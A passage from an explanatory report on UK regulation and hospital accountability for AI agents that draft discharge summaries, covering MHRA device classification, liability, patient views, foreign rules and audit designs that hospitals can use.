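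In July 2026 NHS England and the MHRA wrote to hospital trusts about ambient voice technology, the official term for scribes and related products. The letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), makes users responsible for reviewing and approving any output before anyone relies on it for patient care. Boards must ensure that staff are trained, accountability is clear and incident reporting works. If the product is a medical device, its manufacturer also has legal duties, including registration, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents to the MHRA, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains.

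| | Main duty | What they could have done about "two months" |
|---|---|---|
| Signing doctor | Check and approve the text | Open the specialist's note |
| Hospital | Train staff, monitor the tool and act on incidents | Allow time for checking and audit signed summaries |
| Manufacturer of a device | Monitor the product and report serious incidents | Show "2/52" beside the expansion |
| Manufacturer of other software | Whatever the contract requires | The same, if the hospital insists |

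In England, a patient harmed by a hospital doctor's negligence normally sues the trust, which is liable for its employees. The doctor is unlikely to pay compensation herself, but her employer or professional regulator may still investigate her. Whether she was negligent could depend on how thoroughly a reasonable doctor would have checked the AI's draft, and there is little established practice to judge that by.

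The main difficulty is finding time to check the drafts. When the government announced the NHS tool, the head of the NHS Confederation, which represents health service organisations, said that staff needed enough time to verify drafts because they remained responsible for them (Digital Health News' *AI-assisted tool on FDP will help write hospital discharge letters* (2025)). If a summary used to take 20 minutes, a saving of 30 to 40% leaves 12 to 14 minutes to read and correct the draft and write the parts the tool leaves out. Reading all the notes from an average stay would take about 36 minutes. If a hospital fills the saved minutes with other work, the doctor is responsible for a check she doesn't have time to do.

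Consultants have long answered for junior doctors' text without rereading the whole record. But a consultant can ask the junior why the apixaban should wait two months, and the junior may realise that she misread the note. The consultant knows whether she is careful, checks her work more closely in her first weeks, and can expect her to remember a correction. She also has her own professional duty to get the summary right.

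Most of this is missing when the writer is an agent. The NHS tool doesn't train on patient data, which protects privacy but means a doctor who corrects "two months" on Monday may have to correct it again on Tuesday. The developers can fix the fault only if she reports it or an audit finds it. The person signing is often the junior doctor who would previously have written the summary. She now has to supervise an agent she can't question, usually with much less experience than the consultant who used to supervise her.

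### Where documentation ends and a medical device begins

British law defines a medical device by its intended purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Manufacturers show that purpose in their instructions, labels and advertising. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published with the July letter, applies this definition to nine examples. In one, a product drafts a discharge summary from the electronic record for a clinician to edit. The product is not a medical device if it only presents existing information and isn't meant to recommend anything new.

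The guidance covers voice products, but the same definition applies to other software. On Marsh's ward, the results would probably look like this.

| What the agent does | Likely status in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| Drafts Reid's summary for her doctor to edit | Not a device |
| Lists the night's events from existing entries | Not a device |
| Suggests which patients to see first | Probably a device |
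| Monitors Price's vital signs and alerts staff | Device, Class IIa or IIb |
| Decides that Cole needs a blood test and orders it without approval | Device |

Ranking patients is the hardest function to classify because the MHRA gives no example of it. Software that orders visits by who seems sickest produces new information that affects care, so it seems to count as a device. A supplier could still describe the list as a way of organising the morning. Monitoring software falls into the higher class when a change in the vital signs could mean immediate danger, as a fall in Price's breathing rate might.

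Harmless summaries wouldn't exempt an agent that did all five jobs from regulation. In one MHRA example, a scribe is a device because an optional feature suggests diagnoses, despite an on-screen disclaimer. A summarising tool can also become a device if the supplier adds ranking in an update. Manufacturers have to reassess a product after every change, and the letter asks hospitals to review changes in function too.

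An ordinary scribe becomes a medical device if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even if the software stays the same. A hallucination doesn't by itself give a product a new intended purpose. If a drafting tool invents a repeat blood test, Reid's GP receives a recommendation that no doctor made, but the tool can remain outside the device rules. The MHRA does expect manufacturers to reduce known hazards such as hallucination through design before they resort to warnings.

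The Royal College of Physicians objects that similar products could face different rules because of how companies describe them. It also argues that clinicians and trusts will bear more of the responsibility for a harmful omission when a tool isn't a device (RCP). The college says a summarising tool makes clinical judgements because it selects which facts are important enough to include. The research on omissions supports this view. Leaving out Reid's biopsy could affect her care as much as a wrong recommendation would.

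However, device status would bring less protection than the dispute might suggest. Drafting tools would probably be in Class I, so no outside body would have to certify them before sale. The main protection lost without device status is the manufacturer's duty to monitor its product after sale and report serious incidents. NHS England used to require Class I registration before a scribe could join its list of suppliers, according to the RCP. The trade body techUK calls that requirement a cautious interim position and points out that trusts can still demand device status when they buy (*Ambient voice technology regulation*, 2026).

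The NHS discharge tool closely resembles the example that the MHRA places outside the device rules. NHS England doesn't appear to have announced whether the tool will stay in Class I.

### Patients as the last check

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026) combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts that people chose to send in. Stanciuc reports that one scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one with a similar name, and another left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians.

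In the poll, 69% of people said they would be more comfortable if the clinician clearly committed to checking the text. 37% were comfortable with a scribe writing letters after appointments, compared with 45% for recording and summarising. Of the 2,795 people who'd had a recent appointment, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe being used. Most of those appointments may not have involved one, but patients who don't know that AI wrote their notes have less reason to read them closely.

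Healthwatch wants patients to know whom to contact about an error, and regulators to specify how clinicians should check summaries. It also wants it to be clear who is liable for mistakes. These proposals would help people like Reid, who could ask why her restart date differs from what the specialist told her, but would do little for someone who was confused or unconscious during the stay.

### Rules elsewhere, and rules to come

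EU device law applies in Northern Ireland. Its rules for assigning risk classes differ from those in Great Britain, so a scribe that counts as a medical device could be in one class in Belfast and another in London. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, but the EU has delayed them through an amending law. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026 with staggered dates, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as December 2027 and August 2028. Existing device law continues to apply in the meantime.

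The United States has not yet settled how an agent that acts alone can be approved. In June 2026 ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, chose teams to build the first autonomous agent authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agent would provide round-the-clock specialist care for people with cardiovascular disease. *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians* (Shroff, 2026) describes the three-year programme as a way to make the FDA define a lasting route to authorisation.

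Britain plans to rely less on a single assessment before a product is sold. A national commission made 44 recommendations in September 2026, including staged authorisation and more monitoring of products in use (Mills & Reeve, *AI In Healthcare*, 2026). The government accepted all of them on 6 October (Gowling WLG, *AI In Healthcare*, 2026). The MHRA's priorities for the next year include stronger accountability, but the law hasn't changed yet, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). For now, hospitals have to write many of the protections into their own contracts and procedures.

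### What a hospital can insist on

Choosing an AI scribe from an official list isn't enough to ensure accurate notes. In a review that included simulated consultations, Ontario's auditor general found that scribes recommended by the provincial government regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information (Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026)).

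NHS England expects hospitals adopting AI scribes to prepare a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan (*Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*). A safety case sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough to use, and a hazard log lists how it could harm someone and what the hospital will do about it. For a discharge agent, one hazard might be misreading "2/52" (two weeks) as two months. In the log, the hospital could commit to showing the original abbreviation beside every expansion and to testing the agent on old notes that contain both "2/52" and "2/12" (two months).

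The hospital can then have the agent draft summaries that nobody on the ward sees, while doctors write their own as usual. Reviewers later compare both with the record. If they found no serious errors in 300 of the agent's drafts, the hospital could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. A hospital with 50 discharges a day would have enough drafts in six days. Reviewers working at the speed of the Salford auditors would need about 43 hours to assess them, or twice that if they also assessed the doctors' summaries.

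A silent run shows how good the drafts are but not how doctors will use them. The next step is to launch the agent on one ward and audit the signed summaries, using a stopping threshold the hospital has set in advance. For example, reviewers could check 50 summaries a month, and the hospital could pause the agent if four or more contain a serious error.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance that the audit pauses the agent that month |
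|---|---|
| 2% | About 2% |
| 10% | About 75% |

This rule would rarely stop an agent that was working as expected, but it would miss a fivefold rise in errors in one month out of four. A lower threshold or a larger sample would catch more of these rises. If the threshold isn't fixed in advance, managers who have already paid for the system may find a reason to wait another month.

Audits will still miss rare errors, so staff also need an easy way to report them. A doctor who corrects "two months" before signing has prevented harm, but the same mistake may be in another patient's draft. The GP also needs a contact at the hospital, because some omissions are noticed only weeks later. If each summary recorded that an agent had drafted it, and which version, investigators could look for the same fault in other summaries. This would also meet part of the BMA's demand for labelling.

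After an update, the hospital should repeat its tests before the new version reaches patients. The July letter advises trusts to secure contract rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including when the supplier updates the model. Regulators are also considering change plans agreed in advance, which would let a manufacturer make specified updates without seeking approval each time. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) describes an NHS England team's work on such plans for a summarising tool, covering changes such as a newer model or revised prompts. Monitoring could trigger an update and then show whether it had worked. The team used only synthetic data, so the exercise tested the procedure more than its effect on patients.

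Someone on duty needs the authority to stop the agent at any hour without waiting for the supplier. Switching it off won't recall discharge summaries already sent, so the hospital also needs a list of affected patients and enough staff to telephone their GPs.
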